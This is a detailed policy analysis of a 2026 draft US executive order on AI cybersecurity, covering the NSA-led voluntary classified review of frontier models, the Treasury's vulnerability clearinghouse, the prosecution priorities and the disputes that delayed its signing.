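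*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) argues that the proposed centre made sense for cybersecurity but that intelligence agencies should not control all testing. AI companies also worry that their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and the NSA does not specialise in those subjects. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) objects to the secrecy. The FDA publishes its evaluations and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies classify their work by default. An intelligence-led scheme would therefore have differed from drug approval even if it had been compulsory.

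The May draft did not give the intelligence side its new centre, but it gave the NSA the most important role, deciding which models would qualify. The draft does not mention CAISI, and it mentions CAISI's parent body, NIST, only to require the agencies designing the scheme to consult NIST's director.

The fight had already visibly affected CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had lost the job of director after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, was in charge when CAISI announced its three new testing agreements on 5 May. CAISI took down the announcement's web page on 8 May. On 11 May, Rozen reported for Reuters that the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page.

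A source told Axios that CAISI's staff were told to remove the page but not why. The Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. Neither the White House nor Commerce would say on the record why the page was gone or whether the testing was continuing. The reason may have been that NIST's text called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI, just as Cairncross's office was proposing a rival centre. No official confirmed this, but in June a source told Axios that the removal came as the White House was working out its order, according to *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Removing the page did not in itself end the agreements, and on 20 May a Bloomberg report carried by the Miami Herald still described the testing programme as running.

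### The Beijing trip and the move to a voluntary scheme

Officials had hoped to announce something before Trump's trip to Beijing in the week of 11 May. On 8 May, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) listed three possible executive actions, covering cybersecurity, the testing and release of new models, and the limits a developer could place on the government's use of its models. The last of these was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted banks to take part in whatever followed, and financial companies attended some of that week's White House meetings.

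One industry source told Axios that the administration might wait for the outcome of the summit before making final decisions on AI. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the two governments were considering official talks on the subject. It is unclear how much the summit affected the timing, because officials also still disagreed among themselves. Another industry source said companies needed to know how the government would handle the next breakthrough and did not want to "recreate" the process each time.

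By 8 May the idea of compulsory approval was losing support, according to *US prepares AI security order that omits mandatory model tests* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star. The planned order would instead bring AI companies into existing programmes for sharing information about cyberattacks, run mainly by the FBI and by CISA, the agency that protects civilian federal networks. Companies in those programmes cooperate with officials because it helps them protect their own systems, and AI companies would be offered similar incentives. The order would not exclude Anthropic, though the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk would remain.

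One of the Post's sources said that whether testing should be voluntary was still under debate, and that some people in the intelligence agencies wanted to make it compulsory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives also called for compulsory testing in a letter to Trump. But on 20 May Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that the current draft contained only voluntary vetting. The administration had earlier considered a draft that would have required companies to give officials early access. Her sources added that the current draft left open, for now, what to do if officials judged a model dangerous.

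### What the companies wanted

On Tuesday 19 May, two days before the planned ceremony, Cairncross's office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI, according to a report by The Information summarised in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026). *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reported that industry officials began receiving details from the White House that night. According to a summary of the order, the NSA would have the final say on which models qualified, and other agencies would help it set up a classified testing process within 60 days.

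The main disagreement was over how long the access period should be. Industry officials asked the White House to cut it from 90 days to 14, three people told Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). CNN's Gold and Holmes also heard that some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days (*White House postpones executive order on AI*). Neither article names the companies, so the request can't be attributed to OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

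A developer that waited 90 days could lose customers to a competitor that did not take part. But the government wanted to do more testing than before. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official who had seen the draft said that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. The official said the agencies now felt ready to test models themselves. That might well take longer than two weeks, but no official publicly explained the choice of 90 days.

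One anonymous source told Politico that some in the industry also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. If so, Commerce was wrong to assume that all companies would be reluctant to work with those agencies. It is unclear from this one account how common the view was, and OpenAI publicly favoured CAISI.

OpenAI was the most open about its position. Politico described it as broadly supportive of the order. The week before the planned signing, its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told reporters that OpenAI had called for a version of CAISI's testing to become "sort of a required thing at a national level" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). This went further than the draft, which made reviews voluntary. The request was not necessarily against OpenAI's interests, since a rule for every developer would stop rivals from gaining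 time by refusing a review. OpenAI was also working with the White House on how to release GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and patching software flaws. Lehane was also promoting state laws as a route to national AI policy while Congress was deadlocked, according to Bordelon's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

Anthropic discussed the order with the White House, according to CNN's sources, but did not immediately respond to questions about the plans from Reuters or Bloomberg that week. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a clearer position only in June, after Trump had signed the revised order. He called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. His June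 statement does not establish what Anthropic told officials in May, and a third party need not be a government agency.

Politico had reported concerns that Cairncross, who had spent much of his career as a Republican political operative, lacked the technical skills for his job. The White House responded by pointing to supportive statements from Jason Kwon of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

### The leaks and the published draft

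Until 22 May the public knew the order only through anonymous sources, some of whom described different versions. That morning, the day after Trump called off the signing, Politico published the seven-page text with an article by Cai (2026), *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also printed the full text. The earlier reports were right that the scheme was voluntary, that the NSA would have the final say and that the Treasury would help create a clearinghouse, but they differed from the text on several details.

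| Subject | Reported on 20 or 21 May | Text published on 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Length of government access | At least 90 days before public release (Axios) | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Notice of new models | Developers in the scheme would have to notify the government before major releases (Srivastava) | No duty to notify |
| Design of the scheme | The national cyber director would have 60 days to develop a framework (Mitchell) | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA would have 60 days, and would consult the cyber director and others |
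| Clearinghouse | It would find and fix flaws in unreleased AI models (Gold and Holmes) | It would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches |

The first difference matters most for judging the scheme, because "at least 90 days" suggests a minimum wait, while the published text would have let a developer offer a week. Some of the differences may come from changes between drafts, and others from mistakes by sources or reporters.

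A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy at the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. The account appears in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, which covers the June order, but the clause was already in the May draft. If the source was right, Sacks already had the safeguard he wanted against licensing when he called Trump on 21 May.

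## What the draft ordered for cyber defence

Most coverage of the May draft dealt with Section 3, on the review of frontier models. Sections 2 and 4 took up much of the text and placed no duty on AI developers. Section 2 would have directed federal agencies to strengthen their own defences and help others do the same, which Frazier and Rozenshtein call "about the least controversial thing a government can do". Section 4 would have directed prosecutors to pursue criminals who hack with AI. Trump signed both sections almost word for word in the June order, with the same deadlines, so cancelling the signing ceremony delayed them by 12 days.

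### Duties and deadlines

The deadlines in Section 2 would have run from the date of signing.

| Responsible | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to the cyber defence of national security systems | 30 days |
| Secretary of War | Do the same for the department's own information systems | 30 days |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives and guidance to protect civilian agencies, expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools, and help agencies, states, localities and infrastructure operators get security tools | 30 days |
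| Treasury secretary | Form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 30 days |
| Director of the Office of Management and Budget | Determine whether existing grant programmes have money for applicants developing AI tools that find software flaws | 30 days |
| Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring and placement of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme | 60 days |

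The drafters probably split the government's systems among three officials because CISA's powers do not cover all of them. CISA's binding operational directives are compulsory instructions to federal agencies about protecting their systems. *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that, by law, these directives do not apply to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and military command, or to certain other systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. For the systems outside CISA's powers, the drafters asked only for "appropriate and expeditious action", which would have made it hard to tell whether anyone had failed to comply.

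CISA could already issue directives without a new order, so the draft would have added urgency more than authority. For example, BOD 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June, requires civilian agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. How fast they must act depends on whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control.

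Directives of this kind do not bind private hospitals or banks. The drafters wanted CISA to "facilitate access" by rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The law firm Much Shelist, in *The Trump AI Executive Order*, took the identical wording in the June order to mean that community banks would get government-backed AI tools and help with patching. That reading is generous, because the drafters set aside no money for the purpose and did not require any developer to supply a model, and price was one reason small banks had gone without Mythos. CISA also had 30 days to act, while the officials designing the test for covered frontier models had 60, so there might have been no covered models to offer by CISA's deadline.

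The grant review would not have closed the gap either. It concerned applicants developing tools to find flaws, not usually the hospitals and utilities that need to use those tools, and the budget office only had to determine whether money was available. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) noted that the draft included no hiring target and no budget for hiring.

### How the clearinghouse would have worked

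The clearinghouse was the main new institution in Section 2. According to Bloomberg, the plan earlier in May had been to expand existing information-sharing programmes, but the published version directed the Treasury to form a new body in "voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The draft listed the body's four tasks in a single sentence and left the methods to the agencies. The Treasury set up the clearinghouse from the same text in July, under the name Gold Eagle, so specialists' criticisms of that body also apply to the May draft.

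The work would start with "deconflicting" scans. If ten companies use similar models to scan the same popular program, they waste computing power and overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. A clearinghouse can tell participants who is already scanning what. But it has no influence over anyone who has not joined, as Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she said a more realistic gain would be to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

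Someone then has to validate each report by confirming that the flaw exists and that an attacker could use it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about this step were "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris thinks that validation is still largely human work. They could both be right if a smaller share of the reports is false but there are now too many genuine ones for people to keep up with.

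Once flaws are validated, someone has to decide which to fix first. The government can help because it knows which industries criminals are attacking and what foreign intelligence services are after. CISA uses four questions to rank flaws. It publishes the answers to three of them for every catalogued flaw and leaves agencies to work out the fourth, whether their own machines are exposed. Moussouris thinks the answers to at least two of the four depend on the organisation, and doubts that one central ranking could be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

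The specialists gave the most support to the last task, distributing patches. Many commercial products contain open-source code that their makers never documented, so customers may not know that a flaw affects them. After hackers exploited Log4j, a widely used logging tool, in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A clearinghouse could tell users which products contain a flaw and what to do if they cannot install the patch. It could also publicise users' own fixes for versions the maker no longer supports.

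The clearinghouse could not order a company to fix anything at any stage, as SC Media notes in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Companies also had a reason not to report flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that did so could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives companies some protection from liability when they share such information, but Congress had extended it only to the end of September 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Trump could not extend the act by executive order, and a White House official said that without a further extension the effort would be "fundamentally challenged", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

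### One flaw, from report to patch

A flaw in nginx, a program that runs many of the world's websites, shows how repairs work without a clearinghouse. The security firm Calif found the flaw in February 2026 with help from Anthropic's Claude. According to the timeline in Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), the firm reported it to F5, the company behind nginx, on 10 March. F5 replied the next day, and on 24 March it released a corrected version and published a warning to users. The same day, an AI tool that monitors public code changes read the correction, worked out the flaw and wrote code that triggered a crash.

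If the clearinghouse had existed, Calif could have reported the flaw there too. Its staff could have checked whether another group had already found the flaw, confirmed it was real and judged how urgent it was. They could then have prepared a warning to send to banks and utilities when the patch came out. F5 would still have had to write the patch, and everyone running nginx would still have had to install it. Two weeks was quick, and other cases from 2026 went less smoothly.

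Duplicate reports are a security problem as well as a nuisance. In April Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, said his team was seeing separate groups use language models to find the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before a patch. A contributor to a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) concluded that maintainers should assume attackers already know about any flaw found with a public model, refuse an embargo and fix the flaw at once. On that view, a clearinghouse that merges duplicate reports saves maintainers work, but each day it takes to check and rank a flaw gives attackers more time to find it.

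Maintainers may be slow to fix a flaw even when the report is good. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the large open-source projects he helps coordinate keep reports secret for at most 90 days, and that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Moussouris cites Anthropic's public tally, in which only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reports had led to a patch. She also complains that Anthropic had stopped updating the tally, so it may have missed some patches. In October, two critical flaws led to an emergency in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the bug two years earlier.

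Attacks can also begin before a patch is ready. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the PHP flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that site owners around the world took services offline, mostly as a precaution.

Reports of unpatched flaws can also leak, and a clearinghouse that stores them for many companies would be worth more to a thief than any one company's list. "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" Moussouris asks. She also points out that CISA left keys to some of its cloud systems in a public code repository for six months. The drafters did not state whether the NSA, which the Treasury had to consult, could use reported flaws for spying before the software's maker fixed them.

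Even a prompt, secret repair does not protect a machine until its owner installs it. In July, researchers at Searchlight Cyber spent about $25 and ten hours using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in WordPress, which runs hundreds of millions of websites. Working attack code was circulating within hours of the patch, and attacks began less than two days later. A clearinghouse could have warned website owners sooner, but many of them have no security staff to act on a warning.

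### Why the Treasury was in charge

The drafters gave no reason for choosing the Treasury. CISA and NIST usually lead federal work on serious software flaws, yet for the clearinghouse CISA was only to be consulted and NIST had no role. "It's not clear, just objectively speaking, why Treasury is involved," a technology industry source said in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the choice may reflect the "outsized" part that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had played in AI policy since Mythos appeared, though that would not show that his department could do the job well.

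Supporters of putting the Treasury in charge pointed to the importance of banks. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and Much Shelist's lawyers thought the Treasury's leadership would build financial services into the scheme from the start. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed the revised order, Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin why CISA was not in charge. Mullin replied that the biggest AI threats were "through financial gain" and that Bessent had separate authority that complemented CISA's, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

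The same day, Bessent told senators that banks had the strongest cybersecurity departments and that other industries could learn from them. According to FedScoop, he also said the only change from the earlier draft was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, 30 days instead of 90. But both published texts set that deadline at 30 days. Trump shortened the period for government access to new models.

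Critics replied that this work depends on trust. Researchers and software makers have dealt for decades with CERT/CC, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, and have working relationships with CISA. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury had "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, but Trump had since hollowed out the agency and frozen many of its partnerships. He wanted the government to restaff CISA, though he thought private companies were coordinating repairs well enough without a clearinghouse.

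The critics have the better case. The Treasury knows banks, but the flaws that worried officials were mostly in software that hospitals, utilities and banks all use and that volunteers often maintain. Bessent could have called on CISA's expertise, but the clearinghouse would then have depended on an agency the administration had weakened.

### Existing crimes, new priorities

Section 4 would have required the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit another crime during a break-in. It listed three sections of the federal criminal code: section 1028, on identity fraud; section 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking; and section 1343, on wire fraud, which covers fraud by electronic communication. It also included any other applicable federal criminal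 law.

The section would have changed which cases prosecutors took up first. It would not have created new offences or lengthened sentences, which would need an act of Congress. Breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, whether it is done with an AI agent or by hand. The section set no deadline, and it provided no extra investigators or money, so more work on AI cases could have meant less on others. It would also have done little about attackers in countries that do not extradite them.

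PPC Land warned that the draft could also affect ordinary businesses whose AI agents collect data from other companies' systems. The hacking and fraud laws are broad enough to cover some conduct that might otherwise end in a civil lawsuit, and a presidential instruction could make prosecutors more willing to bring charges. But they would still have had to prove every element of the existing offence. Section 4 would not have put a bank at risk for scanning its own systems with Mythos, because the bank would have authorised the access itself.

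## How the draft's review of frontier models would have worked

Section 3 of the May draft would have given the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a test and design a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models. It would not have started any reviews by itself. If Trump had signed the order on 21 May, the work would have been due on 20 July. The agencies would have had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of NIST, but would not have needed their consent.

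Once running, the scheme would have worked roughly like this:

1. Officials build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 90 days before the planned release to trusted partners.
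5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model.
6. The developer releases the model to the public when it wants to.

The draft gave officials no power to block a release at any of these steps, and it set no penalty for a developer that did not take part.

Lawyers and policy analysts studied this section most closely after 2 June, when Trump signed a text that *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes as nearly identical to the May draft. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences, both in Section 3. The signed order shortened the access period and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. Most commentary on the June wording therefore applies to the May draft too.

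### The classified test and the threshold

A benchmark, such as AISI's simulated company network, is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score different models. The drafters wanted a secret benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" only. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would have fallen outside the scheme.

The threshold would have picked out the models that officials and defenders most needed to see early, so crossing it would not have counted as a failure.

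The drafters did not specify the threshold. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) compares the June order with laws that base their thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model. Laws in California and New York, and a bill that Illinois had just passed, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order. The European Union presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵. The firm's lawyers doubted that the federal definition would cover many more models than these laws do.

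De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that developers can plan a training run to stay just under a computing threshold, and that better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing. Further training that uses little computing can then add abilities without crossing the threshold. Testing what a model can do avoids these problems, but it can't be done until the model exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, suspected officials would end up using a computing threshold anyway. Ball guessed, without offering evidence, that they were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10²⁶.

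The NSA director was to make "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. The phrase follows a sentence about determining the threshold, so on a narrow reading the director would only have decided where to set it. Most commentators assume that the director would also have decided whether each model met it. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that one official would then both write the standard and apply it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory do the assessments and the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already do secret work for the Pentagon and take no money from AI developers.

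There are good reasons to keep the test's tasks secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model on them, which would make the scores meaningless. Neither risk is a reason to keep the threshold secret. De Mooy gives the example of export rules, under which the government has long published the encryption strength or computing performance that brings a product under control, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, proposed that the NSA keep a private set of tasks and let anyone submit a model to be scored.

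The draft let officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which left the choice to the officials. Few people at AI companies have security clearances. Ball complained that researchers might therefore not know whether the model they were training fell under the scheme, even if someone else in the company did. The public would have known even less. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the agencies would also not have had to publish a proposed threshold and invite comments on it, which they usually do when they set standards.

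### From the developer's question to government access

Because the threshold would have been secret, a developer would normally have had to ask whether its model was covered. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote of the June order that "there's no opting-out of the NSA oversight", because the NSA must build its benchmark whether or not any developer takes part. This is only partly true, since the NSA could test a model already on sale without asking anyone but would need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. The designation did not in itself oblige the developer to do anything.

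The draft set no deadline for officials to decide whether a model was covered. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out this gap when Trump signed the June order, according to Mowshowitz. The gap matters because officials would usually have to test a model before they could tell whether it was covered. The 90-day limit applied only to models that had already qualified so, read literally, the draft set no limit on the time spent on the first test.

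A developer would also have had to decide when to ask. If it asked early, officials would test an unfinished model whose hacking skills might improve before release, but if it waited, the answer might come only days before the launch. In August, officials briefing companies on the finished framework encouraged them to submit models as close as possible to the public version, Axios reported.

The draft did not specify what form "access" to a model would take. A developer might let officials send questions to a model running on the developer's own computers, as most customers do. Or it might hand over the weights so that the NSA could run the model on a classified network. Officials could then test it on secret material without the developer seeing what they asked, but anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model. The draft made access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality,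 cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and left the agencies to work out those rules with developers.

Lawyers at Latham & Watkins expected the limits on access to weights to be a major factor in many companies' decisions about whether to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal computers holding sensitive details of several companies' models would attract attackers. It adds that companies might face more probing questions about how they had built and tested their models. The framework that officials showed companies in August partly addressed these concerns. According to Axios, it restricted which government employees could use a model and required secure storage and detailed logs.

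The draft was also vague about what officials would do with a model once they had it. Ball asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. One answer is that they could leave the model unchanged but learn what kinds of attack it made easier and warn the likely targets, or use it to search the government's own systems for flaws. Section 2, which directed CISA to help agencies get covered models where appropriate, suggests that the second use was intended. But the draft set no goal by which officials could judge when they had finished, so it gave no reason for choosing 90 days over some other number.

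### The 90 days before partner release

The draft's review period would have run for up to 90 days before a model's planned release to "other trusted partners". Many accounts wrongly describe it as a period before public release. The word "other" implies that the government counted as a trusted partner too.

Gizmodo printed those words in full, but its introduction refers to 90 days before "wider release", which blurs the difference between release to partners and release to the public. Breaking Defense described the 30 days in the June order as coming before publication. The Washington Times (2026) correctly explained on 22 May that the government's preview would come "ahead of release to partners, let alone the general public". Latham & Watkins makes the same point about the June order.

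Suppose the scheme is running and a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. The table shows the earliest date the government could have the model under the May draft, the June order and the 14 days some in the industry had asked for.

| Maximum access before partner release | Earliest government access | Partner release | Public release | Days from first access to public release |
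|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | 3 June | 1 September | 1 October | 120 |
| 30 days (June order) | 2 August | 1 September | 1 October | 60 |
| 14 days (industry request) | 18 August | 1 September | 1 October | 44 |

If the 90 days had ended with public release, the government could have had the model from 3 July at the earliest, but the draft allowed access a month sooner. The shorthand also leaves out that, under the draft, officials could have had the model to themselves all summer before any bank or power company could use it to look for flaws.

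This example assumes a month between release to partners and release to the public. The draft set no minimum or maximum for that stage, and real cases vary. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic's partners had had Mythos for more than six weeks by the day of the cancelled ceremony.

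The draft did not provide for developers who might not want a partner stage and so would have had no partner release to count back from. The drafters seem to have assumed that everyone with a powerful hacking model would release it to partners first, as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing.

A developer could have shortened the period by bringing its launch forward, since the draft counted from the planned release date. If officials had not finished by 1 September, they could have asked for more time, but Section 3 did not require the developer to agree. The draft did not specify whether officials could keep using the model after that date, or whether they had to delete any copies they held.

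### Choosing the trusted partners

Officials had so far tried to influence the choice of partners informally, as when they opposed the expansion of Project Glasswing. The draft would have given them a regular role in it. Developers in the scheme could "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select partners, with the stated aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

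Neither aim rules out many organisations. A large bank plainly runs critical infrastructure, but a company that writes software for banks might also qualify, as might a university that tests such software or a cloud provider that competes with the developer. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the June order, which uses the same wording, contains no criteria for choosing. The text also doesn't say who would have the final word if, for example, the developer wanted a hospital group and officials preferred a defence contractor, though the developer could have left the scheme.

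Companies chosen for early access could have repaired their systems before attackers had a similar model and started building products with it before their competitors. Ropes & Gray's lawyers predicted a tiered market in which some companies regularly got the best models first. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that officials would have "a lever to pick winners and losers", and that companies left off the list might be less prepared for new attacks. Chilson added that officials had no deadline for giving their views on the partners, so even a friendly review could outlast the access period.

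Published criteria would reduce this risk without revealing anything about the test. Liu proposes that NIST write them, after consulting the NSA and CISA, and base them on what an organisation does. An electricity company could then see whether it was eligible and complain if officials passed it over. The administration did not do this with the June order. In August, the public and much of the industry still did not know who was on the list of partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

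### What the no-licensing clause would have done

Section 3 ends with a clause against mandatory licensing, which begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize". "Construed" means "interpreted", so the clause is an instruction to officials and judges on how to read Section 3. If an agency had cited the section as its authority to require a permit, the developer's lawyers could have pointed to the clause in reply.

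The clause would not have stopped the agency from relying on a different law. It covers only "this section", and Section 5 of the draft preserved the authority that agencies already had by law. For example, the Commerce Department did not need Section 3 to use its export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries and people. The department used them on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the same clause, and Anthropic had to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models.

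Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, calls the administration's conduct a "stark contradiction" of the order. He has a point about the spirit of the clause, since companies had reason to think the government would not decide which models they could release. But the clause did not make the export controls unlawful. David Sacks also read too much into it when he said in June that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. The clause says only that one section does not authorise such a regime, which is weaker than forbidding it.

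The clause also took very little power away from the president, because Congress had not authorized the executive branch to license AI models. The only means of compulsion De Mooy mentions is the Defense Production Act, which Trump could still have invoked in a separate order.

The clause still had some practical value, because any agency that wanted to hold back a model would have had to find another law and defend its use of it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the clause ruled out an "FDA for AI" while the rest of the section built what a compulsory system would need, above all a government test for dangerous abilities. Both points are fair, though a president could easily have revived that option with the help of Congress.

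### What the drafters left open

The most obvious gap in the published text is that it sets out no response to a bad result, as Mitchell's sources had predicted. If the NSA had found that a model could break into most hospital networks, officials could have asked the developer to wait, add safeguards or keep the model with trusted partners for longer. The developer could have refused, and officials would then have had to look for a power outside the order.

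De Mooy thinks a proper process should end in one of a few defined outcomes, ranging from release to restriction under a named law, each with written reasons and a right of appeal. If time ran out, De Mooy would let the developer go ahead. The draft had none of this. Arguably, a voluntary scheme needs no appeal as long as developers can ignore the advice without officials using the result against them in some other way.

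The draft also does not make clear how the scheme would have treated updates. Developers revise models after release, as Anthropic had done with Mythos by May. The draft refers to models "under development", which might or might not include a revision of one already on sale. Sacks said in June that the officials involved had agreed to cover only a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not routine new versions. The draft contains no such limit. With a fixed threshold, every later model at least as good as the first covered one would also qualify, so officials would have had to keep raising the threshold to get the result Sacks described.

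Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A review before release would be especially useful for these models because they can't be recalled afterward. The draft neither included nor exempted them. Axios reported that the August framework covered only closed models, though Mitchell found that officials were considering whether to add open ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* reports that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight systems. If so, exempting these models would leave a likely source of the same danger unreviewed.

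Foreign developers could in theory have joined the scheme, but few would want to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. Ropes & Gray's lawyers think that doing so could also get the developers in trouble with their own governments.

In Axios' report on the cancelled signing, an industry source asked whether a developer that shared a model with the US government for 90 days could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests. The draft did not ban this, but it required nondisclosure rules that nobody had written yet. Mowshowitz feared that a strict reading could exclude AISI during the government's access period, along with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and even the security teams at Google and Microsoft. The question of foreign governments was still open in October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump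 Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to review the models developers would submit. They report that Chilson counted six model releases in one recent three-month period. If all six had been covered, officials would have had about six models to review at once if each developer had allowed the full 90 days, or about two with 30 days. Mitchell reported that CISA, one of the three agencies that were to design the scheme, had lost about a third of its staff since Trump's second term began. The draft provided no new money, and even after the June order, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work and with what resources.

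Finally, the May draft counted its 90 days from a model's release, so a developer could have kept a covered model for its own use without ever reaching that point. A company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time an employee could misuse the model or a thief could steal its weights. Mowshowitz lists both among the risks that the June order did not address.

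## How the signing was called off

On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon, although officials were still arguing about parts of it. By early Thursday afternoon, Trump had called off the ceremony. Journalists soon had at least five explanations, most from anonymous sources.

### The briefing and the invitations

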